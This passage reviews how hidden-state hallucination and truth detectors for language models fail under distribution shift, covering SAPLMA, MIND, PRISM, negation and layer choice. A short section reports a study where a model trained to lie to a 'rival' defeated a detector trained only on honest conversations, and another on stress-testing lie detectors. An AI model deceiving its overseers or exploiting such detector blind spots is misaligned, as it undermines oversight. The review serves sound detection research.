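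For single sentences, MIND had the highest correlation with the labels on all six models, while SAPLMA's scores barely correlated with them. For whole passages, MIND's correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.56, and SelfCheckGPT scored higher on Llama-2-13B-Chat (0.41 against 0.38). The student's rerun gave a sentence correlation of 0.487, nearly matching the 0.486 that Su and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B.

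A correlation near 0.5 means that the scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the labels, so they are useful but far from reliable.

Su and colleagues suggest that SAPLMA did badly because it overfitted to training text that the language model had not generated. That may well be part of the reason, but the result is still surprisingly poor, because Azaria and Mitchell also trained SAPLMA only on written statements and measured an AUROC of up to 0.76 on sentences generated by the same OPT model. The sentences in HELM appear inside longer passages, which may make a detector trained on isolated sentences less accurate. Su and colleagues also don't state which layer they used for SAPLMA, and Azaria and Mitchell found that the choice matters.

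The GPT-4 baseline also looks too weak. Its judgements had a correlation of at most 0.17 with the labels for single sentences. When Srey and colleagues later gave HELM's sentences to GPT-4o, it was right about 70% of the time, compared with about 58% for always guessing each model's more common label. GPT-4o is a newer model, but the prompt may also explain part of the difference. So MIND's lead over the other methods could be smaller than it appears in the table.

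### What the paper's "AUC" probably measures

Su and colleagues also report an "AUC" for every method without defining it. The figures don't fit AUROC, which is how most readers would interpret the term. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, SAPLMA has an "AUC" of 0.30 and a correlation of zero. If 0.30 were an AUROC, the detector would usually give a correct sentence a higher hallucination score than a hallucinated one, which should produce a clearly negative correlation.

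The figures look more like the area under a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of that class that the detector flags. With random scores, the area under this curve is roughly the target class's share of the data, not always 0.5. For Falcon, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, SAPLMA's "AUC" is within about a point of the share of sentences listed as correct. For the other three models, it is lower than that share but still rises and falls with it.

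If this is right, the target class seems to be correct sentences. But every method's "AUC" is higher for passages than for sentences, which makes more sense if the target class is hallucinations, since one hallucinated sentence makes the whole passage count as hallucinated. Perhaps the paper's table of label counts has its two columns swapped. That would also explain why the table, as printed, implies that GPT-J and OPT, two of the weakest models, hallucinated least and Llama-2-13B-Chat hallucinated most.

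All of this is inference. The instructions for the released code also call the metric just "AUC". Until someone confirms which metric this is, MIND's sentence-level "AUC" values of 0.60 to 0.88 should not be compared with AUROC figures from other studies.

### Training on another model's text

Su and colleagues also tested whether a detector needs training text from the model it will monitor. They took continuations and pseudo-labels made with one language model, ran the text through a second model, and trained a detector on the second model's hidden states. They then tested the detector on the second model's own text in HELM. The table shows the correlations for single sentences.

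| Source of training text | Tested on OPT-6.7b | Tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model itself | 0.476 | 0.494 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.414 | 0.381 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.412 | 0.258 |
| MPT-7B | 0.224 | 0.270 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.331 | – |
| OPT-6.7b | – | 0.236 |

Both detectors did best with the tested model's own text. A transformer computes the same hidden states whether it writes a text or reads it back in the same context, so the difference must come from the text and its labels. Plausibly, another model's mistakes often contain words to which the tested model assigns low probability, so the detector learns to spot those words. SAPLMA may have done the same with its randomly swapped falsehoods.

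The benefit of self-generated text also depends on which model's text replaces it. OPT's detector lost only about 0.06 when trained on text from GPT-J or Llama-2-7B, but 0.25 when trained on text from MPT-7B. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best substitute was text from Llama-2-7B, the model it was built from. Su and colleagues tested only two models this way and gave no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

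Even with the worst substitute for its own model's text, MIND did far better than SAPLMA. Training on another model's text lowered MIND's score by 0.06 to 0.26, whereas SAPLMA scored 0.62 below MIND on OPT and 0.48 below it on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Even judging by the worst substitutes, the lack of self-generated text would explain only about 40% of SAPLMA's deficit on OPT and a little over half on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Most of the rest probably comes from other ways in which Wikipedia continuations, unlike isolated statements, resemble HELM, unless Su and colleagues' version of SAPLMA was at fault.

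The comparison by Srey and colleagues favoured SAPLMA instead. They ran the HELM text, which six other models had written, through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave all the trained detectors the same MLP design. MIND, trained on its own automatically labelled data, averaged 54% accuracy. SAPLMA, this time trained on 80% of HELM's human-labelled sentences and tested on the rest, reached 74%.

This test put MIND at a disadvantage because its training text came from a different model than its test text, and because accuracy depends on a threshold that may not have suited the new data. Still, the same detector agreed with about 70% of the pseudo-labels on new Wikipedia continuations, so it had learned something that did not carry over to HELM. It did no better on SAPLMA's True-False sentences, scoring 52%. In both studies, the detector trained on data closer to the test data performed better.

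### Other detectors called MIND

Later comparisons often use the name "MIND" for a detector trained on different labels. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues trained their version on the benchmark's own labels because the original pseudo-labels are tied to the Wikipedia setting. GPT-4o mini had assigned the benchmark's labels. This makes their version a supervised detector much like SAPLMA, and the two perform similarly. On question answering, each had the higher AUROC for two of the four main language models, by two to five points.

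*PARALLAX*, a comparison of 22 methods, tested a version of MIND that assigns pseudo-labels by whether entropy passes a threshold, instead of using the Wikipedia rule. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. This version scored near chance on most of the datasets, but the result is weak evidence about the original MIND because it used different labels.

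## How a change of data defeats a trained detector

SAPLMA and MIND both did best on text that resembled their training data. This is because training gives weight to every feature that separates the hallucinated examples from the correct ones, whether or not the feature is related to truth. For example, if the hallucinated answers in a training set happen to be longer, and the hidden states carry information about length, the detector will partly learn to measure length.

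### The best linear detector

Let $\mu_1$ be the average hidden state of the hallucinated texts, $\mu_0$ that of the correct ones, and $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. Suppose that both classes spread around their averages in the same way, with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that holds the variance of each feature and how much each pair of features varies together. A linear detector with weights $w$ gives a text with hidden state $h$ the score $w \cdot h$.

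Now draw one hallucinated and one correct text at random. The gap between their scores averages $w \cdot \delta$. Each score has variance $w^\top \Sigma w$, so the gap has twice that. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the chance that the hallucinated text scores higher is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

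The best detector makes the fraction as large as possible. Substituting $u = \Sigma^{1/2} w$ and $q = \Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$ turns it into $u \cdot q / (\sqrt{2}\,\lVert u \rVert)$, which is largest when $u$ points the same way as $q$. Translated back, this gives

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

For independent features, each weight is the difference between the classes divided by the feature's variance. Nothing in the formula refers to truth.

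On new data with the same spread but a different mean difference $\delta'$, the weights stay as they were and the AUROC becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta'}{\sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma w}}\right).$$

These are textbook results, and real hidden states fit their assumptions only roughly. But *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) found that the AUROC formula closely matched the measured transfer of truth detectors on three language models. Calculating $\delta'$ requires labelled examples from the new data, however, so the formula can't predict a failure in advance.

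### A worked example

A hypothetical detector reads only two features. One reflects truth and separates the classes by 1 standard deviation. The other is a shortcut, such as answer length, and separates them by 2. The features vary independently, each with variance 1, so $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and $w = \delta = (1, 2)$.

On new items from the same source, $w \cdot \delta = 1 + 4 = 5$ and $w^\top \Sigma w = 5$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(5/\sqrt{10}) = \Phi(1.58) = 0.94$.

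In a second dataset, hallucinated and correct answers are equally long, so $\delta' = (1, 0)$ and $w \cdot \delta' = 1$. The AUROC falls to $\Phi(0.32) = 0.62$. In a third dataset, hallucinated answers are shorter by the same margin, so $w \cdot \delta' = 1 - 4 = -3$ and the AUROC is $\Phi(-0.95) = 0.17$.

| Test data | Original detector, $w = (1, 2)$ | Truth feature alone, $w = (1, 0)$ | Detector refitted on the test source |
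|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Length uninformative | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Length reversed | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

When length is uninformative, the original detector does worse than the truth feature alone because length still accounts for four-fifths of the variance in its scores, and that variance is now noise. The detector already does worse than the truth feature alone once length separates the classes by less than about 0.62 standard deviations. It drops below chance once length separates them by more than 0.5 standard deviations in the opposite direction.

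Anyone comparing the two detectors on held-out items from the original source would choose the one that fails elsewhere. Collecting more data from that source wouldn't help. Marks and Tegmark prove that, under the assumptions above, logistic regression with unlimited data finds exactly the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, so more examples bring the weights closer to $(1, 2)$, not $(1, 0)$.

Research on other classifiers, such as *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), also uses this two-feature model. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) reports that a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when the reliable feature alone would be enough.

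Real detectors can show the same trade-off. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on answers to 20,000 TriviaQA questions, with up to 32 sampled answers per question. A conventional detector for Gemma-2-2b had an AUROC of 0.77 on new TriviaQA questions, but on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA, its AUROC was 0.65 and 0.54.

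They then tried to remove shortcuts in the answers by appending "True" or "False" to each one and training a detector to judge whether the appended word was right. The four combinations of a right or wrong answer with "True" or "False" were equally common, so an answer's length or style could not predict the label. This detector scored 0.76, 0.74 and 0.65. The conventional detectors did better on TriviaQA for two of the three language models, but worse in five of the six tests on other datasets. The two kinds of detector also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

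### Why scores can fall below chance

A detector that has learned nothing relevant should score about 0.5. A score well below 0.5 means the detector systematically ranks texts in reverse, with $w \cdot \delta'$ negative.

A feature that correlates with truth in one dataset can correlate with falsehood in another. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in, the probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth. Adding "not" to the same statements changed the correlation to −0.63. A detector that relied on probability would usually rank false negated statements above true ones.

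A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 still carries information. Reversing the sign of its score turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$, so the 0.17 in the worked example becomes 0.83, which is better than the truth feature alone. But a user needs labels from the new data to know that the sign should be reversed.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports an extreme case. A language model was trained to report a secret value of 0 or 1, given in its prompt, truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". A detector trained only on ally conversations could have learned either the true value or the answer the task called for, since the two were always the same. With a rival they are opposites, and on rival conversations with Gemma-2-9B, the detector's AUROC for the true value was 0.006 at the final layer.

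A detector trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so a score below chance does not prove that the model has stopped representing the truth. This detector had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the secret value outright, so the experiment gives little evidence about how easy it is to detect falsehoods about the world.

Such a low score can also occur without a shortcut in the training data. In *PARALLAX*, a detector trained on RAGTruth scored only 0.44 on RAGTruth itself, so it had learned nothing useful, yet it scored 0.31 on the HaluBench benchmark. An arbitrary direction can happen to align with a strong feature of a new dataset, and it is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way.

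### Three kinds of failure

A detector can fail on new data because it no longer ranks hallucinations above correct outputs, because all its scores shift up or down together, or because the hidden states for that data hold no usable signal. Telling these causes apart requires some labelled examples from the new data. The first step is to measure the old detector's AUROC on them, and the second is to refit the detector on part of them and test it on the rest.

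| Failure | Old detector's AUROC on the new data | AUROC after refitting | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking breaks | Falls, sometimes below 0.5 | High | New weights |
| The scores slide together | Holds | About the same | A new threshold |
| The signal is absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | A different method |

A change of data can break a detector's ranking of true and false statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear detectors on several kinds of truth and lying. Each scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. In one training set, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements were labeled as lies because they broke the user's expectation. The detector trained on this set scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A single detector trained on all the datasets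 did well on each of them, so the hidden states did contain a signal that works across them.

When a detector fails on new data, the cause can remain unclear unless the detector is refitted to that data. Lee and colleagues took the mean difference between the hidden states of correct and hallucinated answers in prewritten pairs and used it to score answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, close to the chance level of 0.5. This could mean that the ranking learned from the prewritten pairs did not carry over to the generated answers, or that the hidden states of the generated answers contained no signal to detect.

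**Shifted scores.** With a threshold halfway between the two classes, the detector in the worked example catches 87% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 13% of correct answers. If answers from a new source are longer by 2 standard deviations in both classes, every score rises by 4. The difference between the classes is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.94, but the detector now flags 75% of correct answers and its accuracy drops from 87% to 62%.

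*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested detectors of compliance, not hallucination, across 20 domains. Their average AUROC barely changed between domains, from 0.952 to 0.943. A threshold set to give 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median of 7% in others, but 26–31% in the worst few per cent of cases. SAPLMA's scores on generated sentences were also too high for the usual threshold.

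A change in how common hallucinations are can look similar. If the threshold and the scores within each class stay the same, 87% of the example detector's flags are right when half of the answers are hallucinated, but only 42% are right when a tenth are. The detector still ranks answers as well as before. This probably explains part of why Rathmayr and colleagues measured a low F1 on the two models that rarely hallucinated, but 0.76 overall.

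**Absent signal.** An absent signal is the hardest failure to establish, because a refitted detector may score near chance for other reasons. *PARALLAX* describes RAGTruth as a benchmark on which all 22 methods it tested fail, though its results table lists one at 0.78. The methods include detectors trained on RAGTruth, such as SAPLMA, which scored 0.46. But *PARALLAX* used only 500 responses, 400 of them for training, and each hidden state had 8,192 numbers. Rathmayr and colleagues had nearly 40 times as many training responses and reached almost 0.9 on the same benchmark. They also used different language models, but their result shows that the signal isn't absent from RAGTruth in general.

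A high score after refitting can also mislead, because the new detector may rely on a new shortcut. In the reversed case above, refitting gives $w = (1, -2)$ and an AUROC of 0.94, although the truth signal alone gives only 0.76. A better test is to train one linear detector on equal amounts of data from the original and reversed sources. The two length effects then cancel, the weights become proportional to $(1, 0)$, and the detector scores 0.76 on both sources.

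### Why an MLP does not escape

In the model above, a more flexible detector would not avoid the shortcut that the linear one learns. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) proves that when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no detector can have an AUROC above $\Phi(J/\sqrt{2})$, where $J = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$ is the distance between the classes measured in standard deviations. In the example $J = \sqrt{5}$, so the limit is 0.94, which the linear detector already reaches. A perfectly trained MLP would rank the texts in the same order and fail in the same way.

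Lee and colleagues found a similar result on real hidden states. An MLP's in-distribution AUROC differed from logistic regression's by at most 0.002 in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

An MLP can separate classes with more complicated shapes than a linear detector can, but its training still rewards any feature that predicts the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) showed this with images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green so that the colour usually matched the label. An MLP classified 87.4% of the training images correctly, but only 17.1% of test images where the colours were reversed. A model that ignored colour could have scored 75% on both.

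More flexible detectors can transfer better once the labels no longer favour a shortcut. With their balanced labels, Bhandari and colleagues found that MLPs transferred better than every linear detector in five of six tests. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA, where all three linear detectors did better than the MLP. On TriviaQA validation data, the MLP had scored highest of the four detectors (0.79) and the simplest linear detector lowest (0.54). On PopQA, the MLP scored 0.57 and the simplest linear detector scored highest, at 0.67. However, PopQA's labels are less reliable because the automatic check marked requests for clarification as wrong answers.

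### Choosing the layer on the test data

Detectors trained on different layers rely on different mixtures of truth-related features and shortcuts. If researchers test them all on the new dataset and report the best, they have used that dataset's labels to choose a detector that happens to work there, which someone without labels cannot do.

The best-scoring layer can look good by chance alone. If the detectors from 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.5, and the test set has 50 hallucinated and 50 correct items, each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06. The highest of 32 independent results would then average about 0.62. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the highest would average less than that in practice.

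*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) calls this practice "oracle" selection and asks researchers to disclose it. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) notes that, on the coloured digits, most of the gains from methods designed to resist the shortcut vanished without oracle selection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several new datasets, since a single choice is less likely to suit all of them by luck.

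It is fairer to choose the layer before looking at the new data. Bhandari and colleagues chose it on TriviaQA validation questions and kept it for every test, and *PARALLAX* fixed its layers in advance. In distribution, this hardly lowers the AUROC. When Lee and colleagues averaged five layers chosen within the training data, the AUROC was 0.954, against 0.952 for the best single layer picked in hindsight. The loss can be larger on shifted data. For SAPLMA, keeping the layer that worked best on written statements lowered the AUROC on generated ones by 0.04.

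## Changes of topic, wording and grammar

The mildest distribution shifts change only the topic or form of a short statement. The language model still reads it, and the detector still judges whether it is true. SAPLMA performed fairly well on new topics in its original test. Changes of form have hurt detectors' performance more, and the best-studied is adding the word "not".

### Negated statements

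In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta. They used Azaria and Mitchell's six topics plus 10,000 statements about capital cities, and read the hidden states at layers 52, 56 and 60. Like the originals, these detectors did fairly well on new topics.

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. For the first test, they trained the detectors only on affirmative statements from other topics. For the second, they added negated statements from one other topic and the affirmative versions of the test statements. The table shows the detectors' accuracy.

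| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | None | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Scientific facts, negated | None | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Scientific facts, negated | Companies | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Companies, affirmative | None | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Companies, negated | None | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Companies, negated | Scientific facts | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

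When the training data had no negated statements, five of the six accuracies on negated statements were below 0.5. If half of the test statements are true, a detector that scores 0.37 must call more of the false statements true than of the true ones. A badly placed threshold can't explain this, because a detector that calls every statement true still gets half of them right.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the detectors had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not in slightly more general settings. One feature they suggest is "true and contains no negation". This doesn't quite fit the measured scores, because a detector of that property would classify every negated statement as false and score about 0.5. A detector that ignored the "not" would score about 0.18 on the negated facts, because its answers would stay the same while the correct answers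 were reversed. The measured scores lie between these two values. The detectors probably responded mainly to whether the subject and the property belong together, and only partly to the "not".

Adding negated statements to the training data raised accuracy, but only to between 0.53 and 0.63. This was a weak test of the remedy because it used relatively few negated statements. For example, there were 550 negated statements about companies among more than 16,000 affirmative ones. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would probably produce better detectors.

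They object, more fundamentally, that a detector can be trained only on statements whose truth researchers can settle. This rules out "France is hexagonal" or a claim that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment. Among the remaining statements, truth coincides almost perfectly with other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online, so a detector that tracked one of those properties instead would score just as well. Adding negated examples breaks the link between truth and one such property, but researchers can't break every such link and still be sure of the labels. The problem matters most for contested claims, where a reliable detector would be most useful.

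Detectors trained without labels have the same problem. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, trains a detector on pairs of statements and their negations to assign each pair confident probabilities that add up to 1. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on their statements, accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.57. At layer 56, the detector met its training objective by recognizing the word "not", giving affirmative statements an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01.

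### A truth direction that flips

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offer a geometric explanation. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane in models including Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, so describing the difference takes two directions. The general direction, $t_G$, points from false to true whatever the grammar. The polarity direction, $t_P$, points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

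Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The hidden state is then roughly

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is an average that has nothing to do with truth. Among affirmative statements, true and false differ along $t_G + t_P$. Among negated statements, they differ along $t_G - t_P$.

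A detector trained only on affirmative statements has no way to tell the two parts apart. If the hidden states spread equally in all directions, it learns $w = t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is then proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

The detector still works on negated statements if the general part is longer than the polarity part. It performs at chance if the two are equal in length, and ranks negated statements in reverse order if the polarity part is longer.

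In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) shows the reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. He wrote true and false versions of each fact, both in affirmative and negated form. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415, which means they pointed partly in opposite directions. If the two directions were equally long, the part that reverses with negation must have been about 1.6 times as long as the part they share.

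When Vicidomini instead fitted the general direction, by adding the two truth directions together, AUROC on negated facts was 0.954. This method requires correctly labelled negated statements in the training data. When he pooled affirmative and negated statements and looked for the direction along which they differed most, without using labels, the result was close to the polarity direction (cosine 0.96) and had little similarity to the general one (0.16).

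*Truth is Universal* reports that a detector based on this account was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies. Bürger later worked on *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight earlier detectors on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and reports that many failed.

### Early layers, late layers and counting

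How a detector handles negation also depends on its layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear detector at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The detectors from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated versions. Detectors from the middle layers onwards handled negation well.

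The formula above explains this. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along each direction. At layer 7, the polarity direction had a share of about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.10, so the ranking should reverse. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, both shares were about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction had the larger share. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-dimensional plane belongs to a transitional stage of the model's processing and is not a universal feature of how models represent truth.

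Choosing a later layer seems to avoid the negation problem for these city statements, but that doesn't fit the older results. Levinstein and Herrmann read layers 52 to 60 of LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, and still found accuracies below chance, and Vicidomini found a near-total reversal halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B. LLaMA 30b is an older model without instruction training, and its detectors were trained on six varied topics instead of one sentence pattern. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. Until someone does, including negated statements in the training data is safer than relying on a later layer.

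Poulis and colleagues also kept the subject matter fixed and made the sentences harder. Detectors from layer 25 transferred well from single statements about cities to conjunctions, which join two such statements with "and". They did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Even a detector trained on these five-city lists reached only 0.82, and one trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on them. The difficulty began with three-city lists, where the model has to count rather than check each city separately, as it can with two. The hidden states themselves seem to hold a weaker signal for these longer lists, at least at the final token and for a linear detector.

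### Typos, word order and translation

Negation changes what a statement claims. Other edits change only its appearance, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* measured their effect on ten models from four families. It used the True-False dataset and three sets of questions (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA), each question joined to one of its candidate answers. The researchers altered the texts in five ways:

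- Typos: between one and five random character edits.
- Punctuation: a stray mark every 25 characters, or as often as every 5.
- Word order: clauses rearranged in the manner of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have".
- Language: machine translation into French and Spanish.
- Negation: an added "not", with the label reversed.

Each altered version had its own new detectors, trained on the altered text and tested on other text altered in the same way. A fall in AUROC therefore means that true and false statements are harder to separate in the hidden states. A detector trained on clean text could do worse on the altered text, but these tests don't measure that directly.

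The researchers used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was to the model. They checked this measure with OLMo, a model family whose training data is public, by counting how often six-token sequences from the statements occurred in that data. Across the altered versions, perplexity and these counts had a correlation of −0.69, so text with higher perplexity tended to have fewer matches in the training data.

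They then fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity. A more negative slope means separability declines faster as the text becomes less familiar. The slopes below are for the MLP detector.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
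| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* concludes that separability declines consistently across models and datasets. Most of the slopes support this, but those for Gemma 3 4B are no larger than their margins of error. The slopes also can't be converted into points of AUROC, because their units are unclear. The paper calls them standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't be lower than −1. The 70B model's steep slopes may partly reflect a narrower range of perplexity, since larger models tend to have lower perplexity on most text.

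AUROC declined even on MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. It started higher on these questions than on the full set but fell about as steeply (−0.67 against −0.53). It was fairly robust on sociology and marketing but declined sharply on world history, which has long questions.

Translation and negation did not follow the general pattern. Translation hardly changed perplexity but lowered AUROC by more than the line predicts. Negation changed neither perplexity nor AUROC. A detector trained on negated statements separates true from false negated statements as well as a detector trained on affirmative statements does with affirmative ones. The hidden states of negated statements therefore contain a usable signal, and the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found came from what their detectors had learned.

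The decline from typos may be somewhat overstated. A random edit can alter a chemical symbol or an atomic number, which changes the fact as well as the spelling. The researchers also chose the best layer on the original texts and kept it for the altered ones, though another layer might have done better on those. They did not test ordinary paraphrases, which are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning. The evidence on paraphrases is mostly anecdotal. For example, Servedio and colleagues got a lower score when they reworded a true statement about Roquefort cheese.

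### Asking the model to judge the statement first

One remedy is to change the language model's input instead of the detector. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called PRISM, which inserts each statement into the question "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?" and trains the detector on the hidden state at the end of the question. When the input is a bare statement, the model uses the last hidden state to predict whatever text might come next, so much of that state concerns the topic. With the question added, predicting the next token well depends on whether the statement is true.

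To choose the question, they measured how prominent truth is in the hidden states. Let $\theta$ be the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of all the states. The variance ratio is

$$R = \frac{\theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2\, \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance. $R$ is the share of that total that lies along the truth direction. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten versions of the question and kept the one with the highest $R$. Averaged over the six True-False topics, $R$ was 0.073 for bare statements and 0.151 with the chosen question.

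They report a correlation of 0.77 between $R$ and a detector's accuracy, but that figure includes the case with no question. Without that case, the correlation across the ten questions is about 0.56 by their numbers, which could easily be chance with so few cases. Calculating $R$ also requires labels, and they used labels from all six topics, including those they later tested on. The main result still holds despite these problems, because the exact wording matters much less than having a question. With a simple detector that uses $\theta$ as its direction, all ten questions raised average accuracy, from 0.56 without a question to between 0.69 and 0.77.

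The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-7B-Chat at its last layer. In the first row, each detector except MIND was trained on one True-False topic and tested on the other five. In the remaining rows, these detectors were trained on affirmative statements from the dataset of Bürger and colleagues and tested on other grammatical forms. MIND was always trained on its own automatically labelled Wikipedia text.

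| Test statements | MIND | SAPLMA | SAPLMA with PRISM | Mean difference | Mean difference with PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other topics | 0.486 | 0.656 | 0.774 | 0.557 | 0.752 |
| Negated | 0.522 | 0.486 | 0.735 | 0.495 | 0.555 |
| Joined by "and" | 0.432 | 0.520 | 0.753 | 0.494 | 0.809 |
| Joined by "or" | 0.497 | 0.503 | 0.533 | 0.501 | 0.558 |

PRISM's gain on new topics is accompanied by greater similarity between the truth directions of different topics. For bare statements, these directions had an average cosine of 0.46. Adding a similar question, "Is the above statement correct?", raised the average to 0.79, so a direction learned from one topic was closer to the directions for the others.

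More varied training data can have a similar effect. Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA on five topics, and it reached 0.83 on bare statements from the sixth at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues trained on one topic at layer 16 of the chat version and got 0.58 for bare statements and 0.79 with the question. The two models differ somewhat, but the comparison suggests that PRISM is most useful when the labelled data covers only one topic.

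SAPLMA and MIND each fail on the kind of text that the other learned from. SAPLMA fails on the HELM benchmark, and MIND's column shows that it does no better than guessing on SAPLMA's own statements. Srey and colleagues also found this failure of MIND with a newer language model. Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy, so a poorly placed threshold could account for part of MIND's failure.

### What the question does not fix

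Detection remains close to chance on disjunctions, which join two statements with "or". SAPLMA with PRISM scored 0.533 on them, and 0.572 with the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat. This is probably because a true disjunction can contain a false statement. A detector that reacts to any falsehood in the sentence would handle "and" correctly but reject many true sentences with "or". The template may contribute too, because "It is the case either that … or that …" can also mean that exactly one of the two is true.

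With the question, the MLP's accuracy on negated statements rose from 0.486 to 0.735, but the mean-difference detector's rose only from 0.495 to 0.555. Zhang and colleagues describe the mean-difference detector as having no adjustable threshold, so it may rank negated statements better than its accuracy suggests. The question did not help on every topic. On the scientific facts, SAPLMA already scored 0.759 without the question, and it scored 0.754 with it.

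If the model has to judge the statement anyway, one could simply use its answer. Zhang and colleagues tried this by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, and got an accuracy of 0.617. They conclude that the hidden states contain more information about truth than the answer does. However, they counted a statement as true whenever "Yes" was more probable than "No". A model that generally gives "Yes" too high a probability would do badly under this rule, even if it gave "Yes" a higher probability for true statements than for false ones. A tuned threshold might have reduced the difference in accuracy between the two methods.

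Improvements were smaller on text the model had generated. For Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to TruthfulQA questions, PRISM raised SAPLMA's AUROC by 0.03–0.06, to about 0.7. The labels came from an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers. PRISM is also slower than a detector that reuses the hidden states from generation, because it must run the finished text through the model again, placed inside PRISM's own question.

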